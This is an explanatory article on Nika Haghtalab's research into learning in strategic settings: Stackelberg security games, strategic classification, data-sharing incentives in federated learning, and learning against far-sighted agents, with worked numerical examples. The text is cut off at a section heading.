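# Nika Haghtalab's research on learning in strategic and multi-agent environments

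## Learning to commit against an opponent who reacts, 2014 to 2016

Nika Haghtalab is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies what machine learning can achieve when the people or programs it learns from have their own interests. She took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Avrim Blum and Ariel Procaccia. The Schmidt Sciences profile *Nika Haghtalab* lists her as a 2023 early career fellow of AI2050, its programme for AI researchers. Her papers cover topics from airport patrols to the alignment of language models. Most of their results are theorems, which depend heavily on what they assume about the people or programs involved.

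Standard learning theory assumes that examples come from a fixed but unknown distribution, such as photographs of trees labelled with their names. The learner fits a rule to the examples it has seen, and the theory bounds how many it needs before the rule does about as well on new ones. The assumption is reasonable for trees, which do not change when someone learns to recognise them, but it fails for an opponent who reacts. If patrols use past records to decide to cover the north pier, a smuggler who notices moves to the south pier, and the records become misleading because the patrols acted on them.

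Haghtalab's tutorial slides *Learning and Incentives* show how bad this can get in the extreme case. The learner must find a cut-off on a line, with points above it labelled plus and points below it labelled minus. This is among the easiest problems to learn from random examples. But an adversary can place each new point in the middle of the interval where the cut-off could still lie, then declare the learner's guess wrong. The learner errs in every round, even though some cut-off fits all the labels.

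Most people who react to a learner are pursuing their own goals, not trying to make the learner fail. A smuggler, for example, wants to land goods and has no interest in spoiling the coast guard's forecasts for its own sake. A learner who finds out what the smuggler wants can use that knowledge.

### The value of committing first

The usual model is the Stackelberg game, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published a model of competing firms in 1934. A principal moves first by committing to a strategy. An agent sees the commitment and plays a best response, which is the action that benefits the agent most given that commitment. The principal may also commit to a mixed strategy, which picks an action at random. The agent then knows the probability of each action but not which one will be picked.

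Here is a version of a small game that Haghtalab uses in the slides and credits to von Stengel and Zamir (2004). Each cell lists the principal's payoff first.

| | Agent: Left | Agent: Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal: Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Principal: Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the principal whatever the agent does. If both move at once, the principal plays Up, the agent anticipates this and plays Left, and the principal gets 1. Suppose the principal instead commits to Down, its worse action, in a way the agent can verify. The agent then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the principal gets 2.

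A mix does better still. If the principal plays Down with probability q, the agent gets 1 − q on average from Left and q from Right. The agent therefore goes Right once q passes one half, and the principal then gets 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. At q = 0.51 that is 2.49. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, and if it breaks ties in the principal's favor the payoff is 2.5. This is the Stackelberg value of the game, the most the principal can get by committing optimally when the agent best-responds. Just below one half, the agent switches to Left and the principal's payoff drops sharply, to 0.51 at q = 0.49.

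Ordinary measures of learning are misleading in this game. Learning theory usually scores a learner by regret, the gap between its total payoff and what the best single choice would have earned if the other side had made the same moves. If the principal plays Up for a hundred rounds and the agent always plays Left, the principal earns 100 and has zero regret, because no choice beats Up against Left. Stackelberg regret is the gap between the principal's total payoff and what the best fixed commitment would have earned against a best-responding agent. That commitment would have earned 250, so the Stackelberg regret is 150.

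The reverse happens to a principal who holds q at 0.51. That principal earns nearly the maximum but has ordinary regret of 0.51 a round, because Up would have earned 3 against the Right moves that were played. Those moves would not have occurred if the principal had played Up. Haghtalab cites a 2019 result by Chen, Liu and Podimata that any algorithm that drives one kind of regret to zero does badly on the other in some games.

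### Finding out what the attacker wants

The analysis so far assumes that the principal knows the agent's payoffs. If the agent actually gets 2 from Down and Right, rather than the 1 in the table, it prefers Right to Left when 2q exceeds 1 − q, or q > 1/3. A principal who doesn't know the payoffs can find this switching point by trying different values of q and watching the agent's replies. The agent plays Right at q = 1/2, so the switching point is below 1/2. It then plays Left at 1/4, Right at 3/8 and Left at 5/16. Ten such halvings locate the point to within a thousandth, and the principal can then commit just above it and earn almost 2.67 a round. Each trial, consisting of one commitment and one observed reply, is called a best-response query, and the number of queries measures how long learning takes.

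Haghtalab's early papers extend this search from the example's single dimension to security games, which have many. The principal is a defender with limited resources, such as patrol boats, and the agent is an attacker who picks one of n targets. The defender commits to a lottery over deployments. Both sides care only about the coverage vector, which lists the probability that each target is protected. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not the day's deployment, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police were already using algorithms to compute the defender's best commitment. Those algorithms relied on estimates of the attacker's payoffs from expert analysis and historical data, so a wrong estimate could produce a poor patrol plan.

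The space of coverage vectors now divides into regions, one for each target that the attacker can be induced to choose, rather than at a single switching point. Within a region, the attacker's choice stays the same and the defender's payoff is linear. If the payoffs are known, the defender can therefore solve one linear program per region and take the best answer. If they are unknown, the defender doesn't know where the borders are, but learns from each query which region a vector belongs to. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala had shown in 2009 that a principal (here, the defender) can learn this way, with a number of queries polynomial in the number of possible deployments. But the number of deployments grows exponentially with the number of guards, so thirty guards with two possible posts each allow more than a billion.

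Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, reduced the count to a polynomial in the size of the game's description. They search among coverage vectors, which have only n coordinates however many deployments there are. Each region is convex, and a random-walk method by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala can optimise a linear payoff over a convex region using only tests of whether a point lies inside it. The method needs a starting point well inside the region, and random guesses may almost never land in a region that is small.

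The defender begins with almost no protection on any target and notes which one the attacker picks. The algorithm then optimises as if the targets attacked so far were the only ones, leaving the rest almost unprotected. If the attacker switches to a new target during this process, the defender has a first point in a new region and restarts the optimisation with that target included. If the attacker ignores the almost unprotected targets even under the best strategy for the known ones, then the best overall strategy cannot draw an attack on any of those targets, and the search for new regions can stop.

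For any error ε and failure probability δ, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a strategy within ε of the best after O(n^6.5 (log(n/εδ) + L)) queries, where L measures the length of the game's description. It assumes that every nonempty region contains a ball of radius 1/2^L. Some such condition is necessary. If an attack on any target but the first would be ruinous, and the attacker chose the first only under one exact coverage vector, no search would find that vector.

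For ten targets, n^6.5 is about three million. This is a worst-case bound, and later work improved it a great deal. Peng and colleagues reached order n³ in 2019. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues reduced it to roughly n by proving that all the regional problems share one solution when the defender allocates resources sparingly. In 2014, however, the number of rounds was a reasonable concern. In a published review of *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, one referee doubted that attackers' priorities would stay the same for so many rounds and asked whether a defender should sacrifice so much while learning.

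The authors replied that they had in mind routine policing, where individual smugglers change but the type of attacker stays the same, and no single loss is large enough to rule out a calibration phase. They conceded that such a phase would be unreasonable in some other settings, and had already called the approach questionable against terrorists in the paper. The theorem also bounds only the number of queries. Computing the best commitment is NP-hard even when the defender knows the payoffs, so the calculations between queries can take exponential time in the worst case.

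### Several kinds of attacker, and attackers who err

A port may face smugglers one week and poachers the next, in no predictable pattern. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2015) let an adversary choose which attacker arrives in each round, but in exchange they assume the defender knows more at the start. Each attacker belongs to one of k types, and the defender knows every type's payoffs, so only the order is unknown. They measure performance by Stackelberg regret, which here compares the defender with the best single mixed strategy for the whole sequence.

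With n targets and k attacker types, if the defender learns the attacker's type after each attack, total regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T n² k log(nk)). If the defender sees only which target was attacked, the bound is of order T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk). Regret per round approaches zero in both cases as T grows, but more slowly in the second. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, leaving out the factors that depend on n and k.

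The proof is difficult because a defender has infinitely many mixed strategies, while standard algorithms need a finite set, and because the payoff jumps wherever an attacker switches targets, as it did at one half in the small game. Balcan and colleagues overlay the types' regions, which divides the space of strategies into cells where every type's choice stays the same. The payoff for any sequence of attackers is linear inside a cell, so the best strategy lies at a corner or, because of ties, very close to one. The number of corners is finite but exponential, and regret grows only with its logarithm.

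When the defender can't see which type of attacker it faces, it has to estimate how often each type appears from the targets that are attacked. The survey chapter *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2017) gives a simple example with two targets and one guard. One type of attacker gains 1 from hitting either target unguarded, and the other cares only about target 1. If the defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 one third, the first type attacks target 2 and the second attacks target 1, so a single attack reveals the type. Often no single strategy separates all the types. Balcan and colleagues proved that the defender can still get unbiased estimates of how every strategy under consideration would have done by trying k well-chosen strategies, each once at a random moment in every block of rounds.

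The defender cannot do without the list of types. For any T, they construct a game with fewer than 2^(T+1) types in which every algorithm has regret of at least T/2, even if it learns each attacker's type after the attack. The construction reuses the cut-off trick. Each attacker picks the harmless target only if the defender's mix falls within a certain interval, and each new interval is one half of the previous one, chosen by coin flip. The defender guesses the wrong half every other time on average, but because the intervals are nested, a single fixed mix would have been right in all T rounds.

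Both papers also assume that the attacker knows the defender's odds exactly and never errs in choosing. The first assumption can be relaxed a little when the defender learns the types, because one version of the 2015 algorithm keeps the same mix for about √T rounds at a time, which gives attackers time to watch and work out the odds. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) drops the second assumption. Its attacker follows quantal response, a rule from the study of human choice in which the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to e raised to the attacker's utility for t. The attacker is therefore more likely to choose a better target, but has some chance of choosing any target.

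The defender can learn much more easily from an attacker who makes errors than from a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational attacker reveals only their favourite target under each defender strategy. An attacker who errs, when facing the same strategy many times, reveals how all the targets compare by how often they attack each one. The logarithm of the ratio between two targets' attack probabilities equals the difference between their utilities, so each strategy gives n − 1 linear equations. If each utility is a linear function of the coverage probability, there are 2n − 1 unknowns, since only differences between utilities matter. Two strategies therefore give one equation too few, and three are enough.

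The three strategies must differ enough from one another, and no target's probability of attack can be too small. The defender then needs only polynomially many observations of each strategy to learn the utilities to within ε. For ε up to 1/4, the strategy computed from these utilities is within 8ε of the best. The defender can pick three strategies that already look good, or use old records. Haghtalab and colleagues contrast this with earlier query methods, including Haghtalab's own, which cannot use old records and may require the defender to try very bad strategies before finding a good one.

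In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, more than 2,000 observed attacks per strategy brought the error in the predicted attack probabilities down to 0.02 or less. That number is not unreasonable for wildlife protection, since each snare counts as an attack and rangers in some areas find over a thousand a year. The data from human subjects had only 30 to 50 attacks per game, and the true utilities were unknown, so Haghtalab and her coauthors compared how well different triples of strategies predicted the observed attacks. The triple whose strategies differed most from one another predicted better than the triple whose strategies differed least in 19 of 22 games in one data set and 7 of 8 in another. Real patrol records are harder to use because they show where rangers went but not the probabilities with which they chose their routes. Someone has to decide which patrols, such as those from a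 single winter, to treat as drawn from the same probabilities.

The attacker in the 2016 paper makes mistakes but does not try to mislead the defender. The 2014 and 2015 guarantees need a stricter assumption, that each attacker responds truthfully by hitting the target with the highest payoff in that round, without considering how the defender will use the response. This is plausible for someone who attacks once, but less so for the single attacker in the 2014 paper, who is present for the entire calibration phase and then faces the resulting strategy. In the small game with hidden payoffs, an agent who feigned a switching point of nine tenths would lead the principal to commit to playing Down about nine tenths of the time. The agent would then earn 1.8 a round, compared with about 0.67 for responding honestly. Haghtalab and colleagues later studied this case, assuming that long-lived agents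 will not volunteer information that a learner can use against them.

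## People who change their features or hold back data, 2020 to 2025

A college that admits students by exam score faces a milder version of the coast guard's problem, because applicants prepare for the rule it announces and their scores therefore depend partly on that rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name and standard form, in which the people being classified can spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. The paper treats it as a Stackelberg game in which the principal commits to a classifier and the agents, the people it classifies, then respond. In the paper's example, the number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books that no one reads.

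Suppose a college wants to admit the applicants who would score 50 or more without special preparation. Passing is worth 1 to every applicant, and each extra point takes effort worth 0.1. If the pass mark is 50, an applicant who would score 43 puts in effort worth 0.7 to gain seven points and comes out 0.3 ahead. Assuming that applicants who would just break even also prepare, everyone who would score 40 or more passes, so the college admits many applicants it didn't want. It can correct for this by raising the mark to 60, because only applicants who would score 50 or more then find it worthwhile to reach the mark. But the higher mark also makes some qualified applicants work for a place they would have got without preparation if nobody had reacted to the rule. An applicant who would score 52, for example, now has to put in effort worth 0.8.

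Hardt and colleagues showed that a principal can make this kind of correction almost optimally when costs are separable. Roughly, this means that each set of features has a price that doesn't depend on where the person started, as with books. Everyone who changes their features then chooses the cheapest set that passes. Under any published rule, the people who get in are those whose original features are worth more than some cut-off, so the principal only has to choose the cut-off. It can find a good one from labelled examples even when the true classifier is too complicated to learn efficiently. With general costs, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard.

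### Choosing a rule that makes people better

The college that raises its mark to 60 treats every extra point as fake. This is right when the points come from unread books, but wrong when a student gains ten points by understanding the material. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes causal features, which change a person's real qualifications when they change, from proxies, which don't. Changing a proxy is gaming, while changing a causal feature is improvement, which a principal may want to encourage.

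*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies how to score people so that they improve their true quality. Each person has a vector of features x and a true quality f(x), but the principal sees only some of the features, written Px, where P is a projection. The principal chooses a scoring rule g based only on Px. People then change their features to maximize their score minus their effort, which is c per unit of distance moved. The principal wants the rule that maximizes the average f after everyone has moved. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) had studied a similar aim for a single person with a known starting point, whereas here the rule must suit a whole population.

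When quality and the score are both weighted sums of features, the best rule is the projection of the quality weights onto the visible features. If quality depends equally on knowledge, writing and persistence, but the college can't see persistence, the best score weights knowledge and writing equally. People improve in whatever direction the score rewards, and among the directions the college can reward, this one raises quality fastest. Books in the attic get a weight of zero however well they predict success, because buying them adds nothing to quality. The principal needs no data about the population, but it must already know how each feature affects quality. The theorem gives the best direction for people's effort but no realistic amount. In this model, reward and effort both grow in proportion to how far a person moves, so each person either stays put or improves without limit.

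Pass marks need a different analysis because only people within reach of the mark respond. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which the projection does badly. In one numerical version, everyone scores 0 in writing, knowledge is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a pass is worth one unit of effort. Everyone can reach a mark of 1 on a test of writing alone, and average quality rises by 0.58. When a test weights writing and knowledge equally, only about 7% of people are within reach of its mark. They move half a unit on average, and average quality rises by less than 0.03.

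The gain from a pass mark is the amount each unit of movement raises quality, multiplied by the total distance people move. The algorithm tries a grid of values for the first factor and, for each value, looks for the rule with the most people within reach of the mark. That rule may not produce the most movement, since some of those people may already be almost at the mark. If at least half of them start in the farther half of the band within reach, each of those moves at least half the maximum distance, so the total is at least a quarter of what it would be if everyone in the band moved the maximum distance. Otherwise, the algorithm raises the mark by half the width of the band, so that the people who were close have farther to go. It therefore guarantees a quarter of the best possible gain, minus a small error ε.

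This guarantee requires that the principal know the quality function, that everyone face the same cost of effort, and that the population's features include some random noise, so that a slight change in the rule cannot change the result abruptly. The algorithm relies on a subroutine, which the paper calls an oracle, to find the band containing the most people. Related problems are hard in the worst case, although existing tools often do well in practice. If the principal doesn't know the population, it can use a sample of people who have not yet reacted to any rule. The sample size grows in proportion to the number of visible features and to 1/ε².

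### Groups that settle at unequal levels

A rule that rewards improvement may still reward it more in one group than another. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) models an employer that keeps updating its hiring rule. Each person decides whether to invest in a qualification, then receives the features that the employer sees. Equally qualified people from different groups can have different features, for instance because referees describe competent men and women in different terms. People invest if the qualification raises their chance of acceptance by enough to justify the investment. The employer then picks the most profitable rule for the new population, and the cycle repeats.

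In one of the paper's settings, two groups of equal size have features that follow the same bell curve in every direction. A straight line through the centre separates the qualified from the unqualified in each group, but the two lines differ. Suppose they cross at 45 degrees, acceptance is worth 0.8, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. If the employer uses group A's line, it judges A perfectly, and 80% of A invest in qualifying. In group B, it accepts 75% of the qualified and 25% of the unqualified. Qualifying therefore raises a B member's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.4, so only 40% of B invest.

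Most qualified people now come from A. As long as a good hire earns the employer more than a bad one costs, A's line stays the most profitable, and the inequality persists even though B is not inherently worse. An outcome that favours B is equally stable. A line halfway between the two would lead 60% of each group to invest, but even the smallest difference between the groups moves the employer towards one group's line, where it also earns more. If bad hires cost more than good ones earn, the employer switches back and forth between the lines.

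Liu and colleagues consider two remedies. One is for the employer to use a separate rule for each group, if it knows each person's group and the law allows it. When a perfect rule exists within each group, separate rules never leave a group worse off than a joint rule would, and in the example they bring both groups to 80%. Without perfect rules, a single group can have several stable levels of investment, and a separate rule can keep it at a low one. In simulations based on US credit scores, with evenly spread costs, separate rules raised qualification rates among White and Asian borrowers and lowered them among Black and Hispanic borrowers. These changes were under 3 percentage points, but other cost distributions produced much larger ones.

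The other remedy is to subsidise qualification, for example through tuition grants. A general subsidy always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even without a perfect rule, but the process may not reach it. In the simulations, moderate subsidies helped the group that received them, but very large ones set off cycles that lowered its average qualification rate, and large subsidies sometimes reduced investment in other groups. The model assumes that the employer has accurate error rates for everyone, whereas real employers learn only how the people they hired turned out. It also assumes that people control whether they qualify, which is doubtful for a borrower who defaults because of a recession.

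### When people don't know the rule

The main objection to this line of work is that people seldom know the rule or respond to it optimally. Podimata describes full knowledge as far from reality and traces the assumption to the field's origins in Stackelberg games. Researchers have proposed several models of partial information, but none has become standard. The objection matters for the projection result because applicants who misjudge the weights will put their effort in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues' model assumes somewhat less knowledge, because people in it can judge the value of investing from how others in their group have fared.

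One reply is to model what people believe. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), agents start with the same probabilities over possible rules, and the principal may reveal true but incomplete information. This can make its decisions more accurate than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose the college's mark is 55, and applicants think 55, 80 and 90 equally likely. Moving to 55 has a one-in-three chance of success, so nobody below about 51.7 tries, and the college loses some applicants it wants. If it announces the mark, everyone from 45 up gets in. If it says only that the mark isn't 90, the chance rises to one half, and exactly those from 50 up get in. The disclosure policy can also affect groups differently. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) analyzes how the gap between groups depends on their prior beliefs and on how noisy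 the released information is.

Another reply is to model people's mistakes. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) adds noise to the features people aim for, and finds that the best pass mark is then less pessimistic than under exact best responses. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh found that study participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, especially when the rule had many features or very uneven weights. Such errors can help a firm by making people worse at gaming the rule, but they can also hurt it if qualified people fall short of the pass mark while unqualified people overshoot it.

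The best evidence that these corrections are worth making is a large field experiment in Kenya, reported by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Decision rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate outperformed standard ones. People evidently responded enough for the correction to improve the decisions, whether or not they responded optimally. People who face a rule repeatedly may also plan ahead, and Haghtalab and colleagues later bounded the principal's regret in that case.

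### Sharing the burden of collecting data

People can also affect a learner by deciding how much data to supply. In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone users train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Each participant benefits from the others' contributions and so has a reason to contribute less.

In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) assume that each participant wants to collect as little data as possible while getting a model accurate enough for its own purposes. An arrangement is stable if no participant could reduce its contribution and still reach its accuracy target. It is envy-free if no participant could swap contributions with someone who gives less and still reach its target. An envy-free arrangement always exists, since everyone can give the same amount. A stable one exists if contributions can vary continuously,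 a participant's own data always help it at or above some minimum rate, and other participants' data never help it faster than some maximum rate.

Without such conditions, there may be no stable arrangement. Blum and colleagues describe three participants in a ring, where each can take one sample or none, and a sample meets the needs of its owner and the next participant. Any two samples are enough for everyone, but one of the two contributors is always covered by the other's sample and can stop, which leaves the third participant without what it needs.

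Stable arrangements can also require much more data than necessary. For example, a central hospital and 100 clinics might each need the equivalent of one unit of their own data. A unit from the hospital is worth a tenth of a unit to each clinic, and a unit from a clinic is worth a tenth of a unit to the hospital, but the clinics' data are useless to one another. The hospital could meet everyone's needs by supplying 10 units, the smallest possible total. But it needs only one unit for itself, so it would supply less. In the only stable arrangement, each clinic supplies one unit and the hospital supplies nothing, for a total of 100. Blum and colleagues use a structure like this to prove that, with k participants, the best stable or envy-free arrangement can require about √k times as much data as the optimum. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses a two-participant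 example to show that the ratio for stable arrangements can grow without limit as the accuracy target becomes stricter.

In other cases, any best stable arrangement is also optimal for the whole group. This is true when benefits add up linearly and are mutual, as in the hospital example, all participants have the same target, everyone contributes, and each participant's own data matter more to it than everyone else's combined. The central hospital does not meet the last condition, because the clinics' data together are worth ten times as much to it as its own.

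Blum and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which four simulated participants trained a model to recognise handwritten characters. Under federated averaging, a standard method that assigns everyone the same amount of work, a participant who used only 25% of its data still had a 94% chance of reaching its accuracy target by the tenth pass through the data. The chance was 45% under a method that shifts work towards participants who haven't met their targets. The standard method is therefore much further from stable, although the simulated participants didn't choose how much data to contribute.

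### What a platform can do with information or money

These results assume that participants know how useful their data are to others. Often only the platform running the collaboration knows this. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Platforms for Efficient and Incentive-Aware Collaboration*, ask whether the platform can use this knowledge to reduce the total work. Their main example has two connected centres, each linked to many outer participants. Everyone needs one unit of work from themselves and their neighbours combined. If each centre contributes one unit, everyone's need is met with a total of 2. But each centre then gets the unit it needs from the other, so it would rather stop contributing. With 5,000 outer participants on each side, every stable arrangement needs at least 5,001 units.

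Suppose participants know the shape of the network but not their own place in it. The platform commits to a random procedure that sends each of them a private recommendation. Someone told to work can't tell whether they are a centre whose neighbour is already working or an outer participant whom nobody else will cover, so stopping is risky. The platform must choose the probabilities so that following the recommendation is always in the participant's interest.

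When all links have equal strength, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a scheme with two recommendations can keep the total within order √n of the optimum for n participants, and that no scheme can improve on this order for every network. In the example, that is about 200 units, ignoring a constant factor. When links differ in strength, the fair benchmark is the best plan that asks nobody to do more than they would do alone. Three recommendations then keep the total within a factor of order n^(3/4) of that plan's, or n^(2/3) if no link is too weak. A separate family of schemes always does strictly better than telling everyone their position, if improvement is possible. These results require that participants trust the platform's commitment and do not learn their positions, which may be hard to prevent if they compare recommendations.

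A platform can also pay participants to contribute data. In simulations with three participants, *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) found that rewards based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, raised contributions above the socially optimal level without raising welfare.

*Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2023) studies a firm that pays a provider to collect data and train a model. The firm can't see how much data the provider collects, and doesn't know how accurate the best possible model would be. The paper proposes a linear contract, which pays the provider in proportion to the model's accuracy on a test set. A provider who maximises expected payment cares only about average accuracy, so noise in the test doesn't change its effort. Even one test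 example is enough if the provider can't see it in advance.

The contract gives the firm at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it could earn if it were fully informed. Suppose perfect accuracy is worth 1 to the firm, the best possible model is 90% accurate, and a model trained on n samples falls short of that by 10/n. Each sample costs 0.00001. A fully informed firm would order 1,000 samples, get 89% accuracy, pay 0.01 and keep 0.88. The linear contract pays the provider a quarter of the model's accuracy. The provider collects 500 samples, reaches 88% and receives 0.22, which leaves the firm 0.66, or 75% of the ideal. Most of the loss comes from overpaying the provider, since halving the data lowers accuracy by only one point.

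To set the rate, the firm must know how quickly errors fall as data grow. The guarantee holds only if samples are cheap enough and the best possible error is low enough, but the firm doesn't need to know either figure. In a version with T rounds, the provider starts out unsure what the firm needs and learns from the payments it receives. Repeated linear contracts then give the firm regret of order T^(3/4), compared with the T^(2/3) it could achieve without delegating.

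## Agents who plan ahead or learn in return, 2022 to 2026

Suppose the principal in the two-by-two game is searching for the agent's switching point, and the agent acts as if it prefers Right only when the principal plays Up with probability 0.2 or less. This lowers the principal's eventual payoff from 2.5 to 2.2 a round and raises the agent's from 0.5 to 0.8.

Pretending lowers the agent's payoff during the search. When the principal tries Down with probability 0.6, the agent gets 0.4 from Left but could have had 0.6 from Right. It gives up 0.2 in that round to gain 0.3 in every round after the search. Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on how soon the gain begins and how much the agent cares about the future.

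### Reacting late

The 2022 paper on non-myopic agents by Haghtalab and colleagues, since published in *Operations Research*, delays the start of the gain. Its agent discounts the future by a factor γ per round, so with γ = 0.9 a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 one round later and 0.81 two rounds later. This can be read as a 10% chance that the agent leaves after each round. The expected number of rounds it stays is then T_γ = 1/(1 − γ), which is ten here. The principal commits to a learning algorithm before the first round, and the agent, knowing this algorithm and both sides' payoffs, plans accordingly.

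The principal's remedy is to ignore each response until D rounds later. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers an action that earns it over ε less this round than its best response would. The principal's next D − 1 moves are the same either way. From then on the lie may change everything, but the agent can gain at most 1 in each round, and the discounted sum γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … equals T_γ γ^D. The lie therefore doesn't pay if T_γ γ^D is at most ε. Since γ = 1 − 1/T_γ is never more than e^(−1/T_γ), this condition holds for

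D = ⌈T_γ log(T_γ/ε)⌉,

where the logarithm is natural and the brackets mean rounding up. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the product is 10 × log 1,000, or 69.1, so D is 70. In the small game, a gain of 0.3 a round is worth 2.7 to the agent if the principal reacts at once, but less than 0.002 if it reacts 70 rounds later. That is too little to justify giving up 0.2. More patient agents require much longer delays: with γ = 0.99, D is 922.

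Even with delay, the agent may lie when doing so lowers its payoff by less than ε. The principal therefore needs an algorithm that works even if the agent picks the most misleading of its near-best responses. This is easy in the small game. If the principal plays Down with probability q, the wrong answer lowers the agent's payoff by |2q − 1|, so with ε = 0.01 the agent can lie only when q is between 0.495 and 0.505. A principal who allows for this and settles on q = 0.51 still earns 2.49.

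In a security game with many targets, false answers can appear anywhere near the borders between regions, where the defender's payoff also jumps. The 2016 method for attackers who make mistakes doesn't help, because it requires errors to follow a known random pattern. In strategic classification, by contrast, a near-best response changes the principal's loss only slightly.

### Using the waiting time

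The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation. Each copy moves once every D rounds, by which time it has always received the response to its previous move. But every copy has to learn from scratch, so regret can be up to D times as large.

A learner often loses less by asking one question and then playing the best strategy found so far while waiting. Haghtalab and colleagues apply this to a seller facing a returning buyer, who values a good at a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The seller posts the midpoint of the range of possible remaining values and allows for lies that misstate the value by up to a quarter of that range. A refusal then rules out the top quarter of the range, and a purchase rules out the bottom quarter. During the wait, the seller charges slightly less than the lowest remaining value. The buyer accepts because the seller ignores responses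 in those rounds, so refusing would only mean missing a bargain.

Each answer shrinks the range by a quarter, so the seller loses about a quarter less per round in each successive wait. The total loss over all the waits is therefore a modest multiple of the loss in the first. Total regret is of order log T + T_γ log T_γ, so the agent's patience adds a separate term instead of multiplying the log T term. More generally, Haghtalab and colleagues show that any algorithm that processes responses in batches of B rounds can run with a delay of B at no more than twice the regret. Two copies of the algorithm take alternate batches, so each waits a full batch between turns.

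### Clinch

The 2022 paper's Clinch algorithm reduces the number of queries needed in security games to roughly n. It looks for a coverage vector that protects only targets the attacker would be willing to attack. Among such vectors, the best one for the defender is also the one that minimizes the attacker's highest payoff.

Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on the attacked target's coverage in the best vector. Suppose the attacker picks target 3 while its coverage is 0.4. The best vector must then give target 3 coverage of at least 0.4, because it makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible. With less coverage, target 3 would be worth more to the attacker than the attacker's best option is now.

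The method is simplest with one guard, whose coverage probabilities sum to 1. The defender keeps a minimum probability for each target, starting at zero, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the targets. In an example with two targets, the attacker gains 1 from the first and 1/2 from the second if they are unguarded, and nothing if they are guarded. The defender first covers each target half the time. The attacker picks the first target, so its minimum rises to 1/2. The defender splits the remaining half evenly and tries 3/4 and 1/4. The attacker now prefers the second target, so its minimum rises to 1/4. The next trial is 5/8 and 3/8, and the trials converge to the best probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3.

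With n targets, each attack fixes 1/n of the remaining probability. For ten targets, 44 attacks leave less than 1% unassigned. The defender then breaks the attacker's tie by slightly lowering the coverage of the contested target it would prefer to have attacked.

The general version tries the centre of gravity of all the vectors still possible, and usually removes a constant share of their volume with each attack. It finds every coverage probability in the best vector to within δ, using on the order of n log(Cn/δ) queries, where C limits how quickly payoffs change with coverage. No algorithm can do much better, because writing down the best vector takes about n log(1/δ) bits and each attack supplies only about log n. To tolerate lies, Clinch lowers each minimum by Cε. Clinch requires the attacker's payoff to fall steadily, though not necessarily linearly, as coverage rises, and any target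 that can attract an attack must do so over a range of coverage levels.

In simulations with 100 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues found that Clinch needed fewer than 2,000 queries. The 2019 method with the n³ bound needed more than 2 million in games with random payoffs and more than 100 million in a nearly symmetric game.

A batched version of Clinch has regret of order n(log T + T_γ) against an attacker with a known discount factor, leaving out logarithmic factors that depend on the game and on T_γ. If the defender doesn't know the discount factor, it can run about log T copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The attacker may mislead the copies with short delays, so the defender starts from the conclusions of the slowest copies and adds those of faster ones only while all the conclusions are consistent. This raises regret to roughly n log T (log T + T_γ).

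Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated attackers who plan ahead. When the batches were too short relative to the attacker's patience, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, but the version with many copies avoided this. The simulated attackers were less cunning than those the theorem covers, because they evaluated each lie as if they would respond honestly afterwards.

For strategic classification with d features, Haghtalab and colleagues rotate among D copies of the learning algorithm, where D is the delay in rounds, and the increase in regret is small. Each copy runs for T/D rounds and has regret of order √d (T/D)^(3/4), so the total is of order D^(1/4) √d T^(3/4). A delay of 100 rounds therefore roughly triples regret. In terms of the agent's patience, T_γ, the bound is of order T_γ^(1/4) √d T^(3/4) + d², up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the principal knows γ, that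 only people with the unfavourable true label change their features, and that the effort of changing them rises steeply enough to keep near-best responses close to best ones. The long-lived agent might be a tutoring school that prepares new students for the same exam each year.

### The slower side leads

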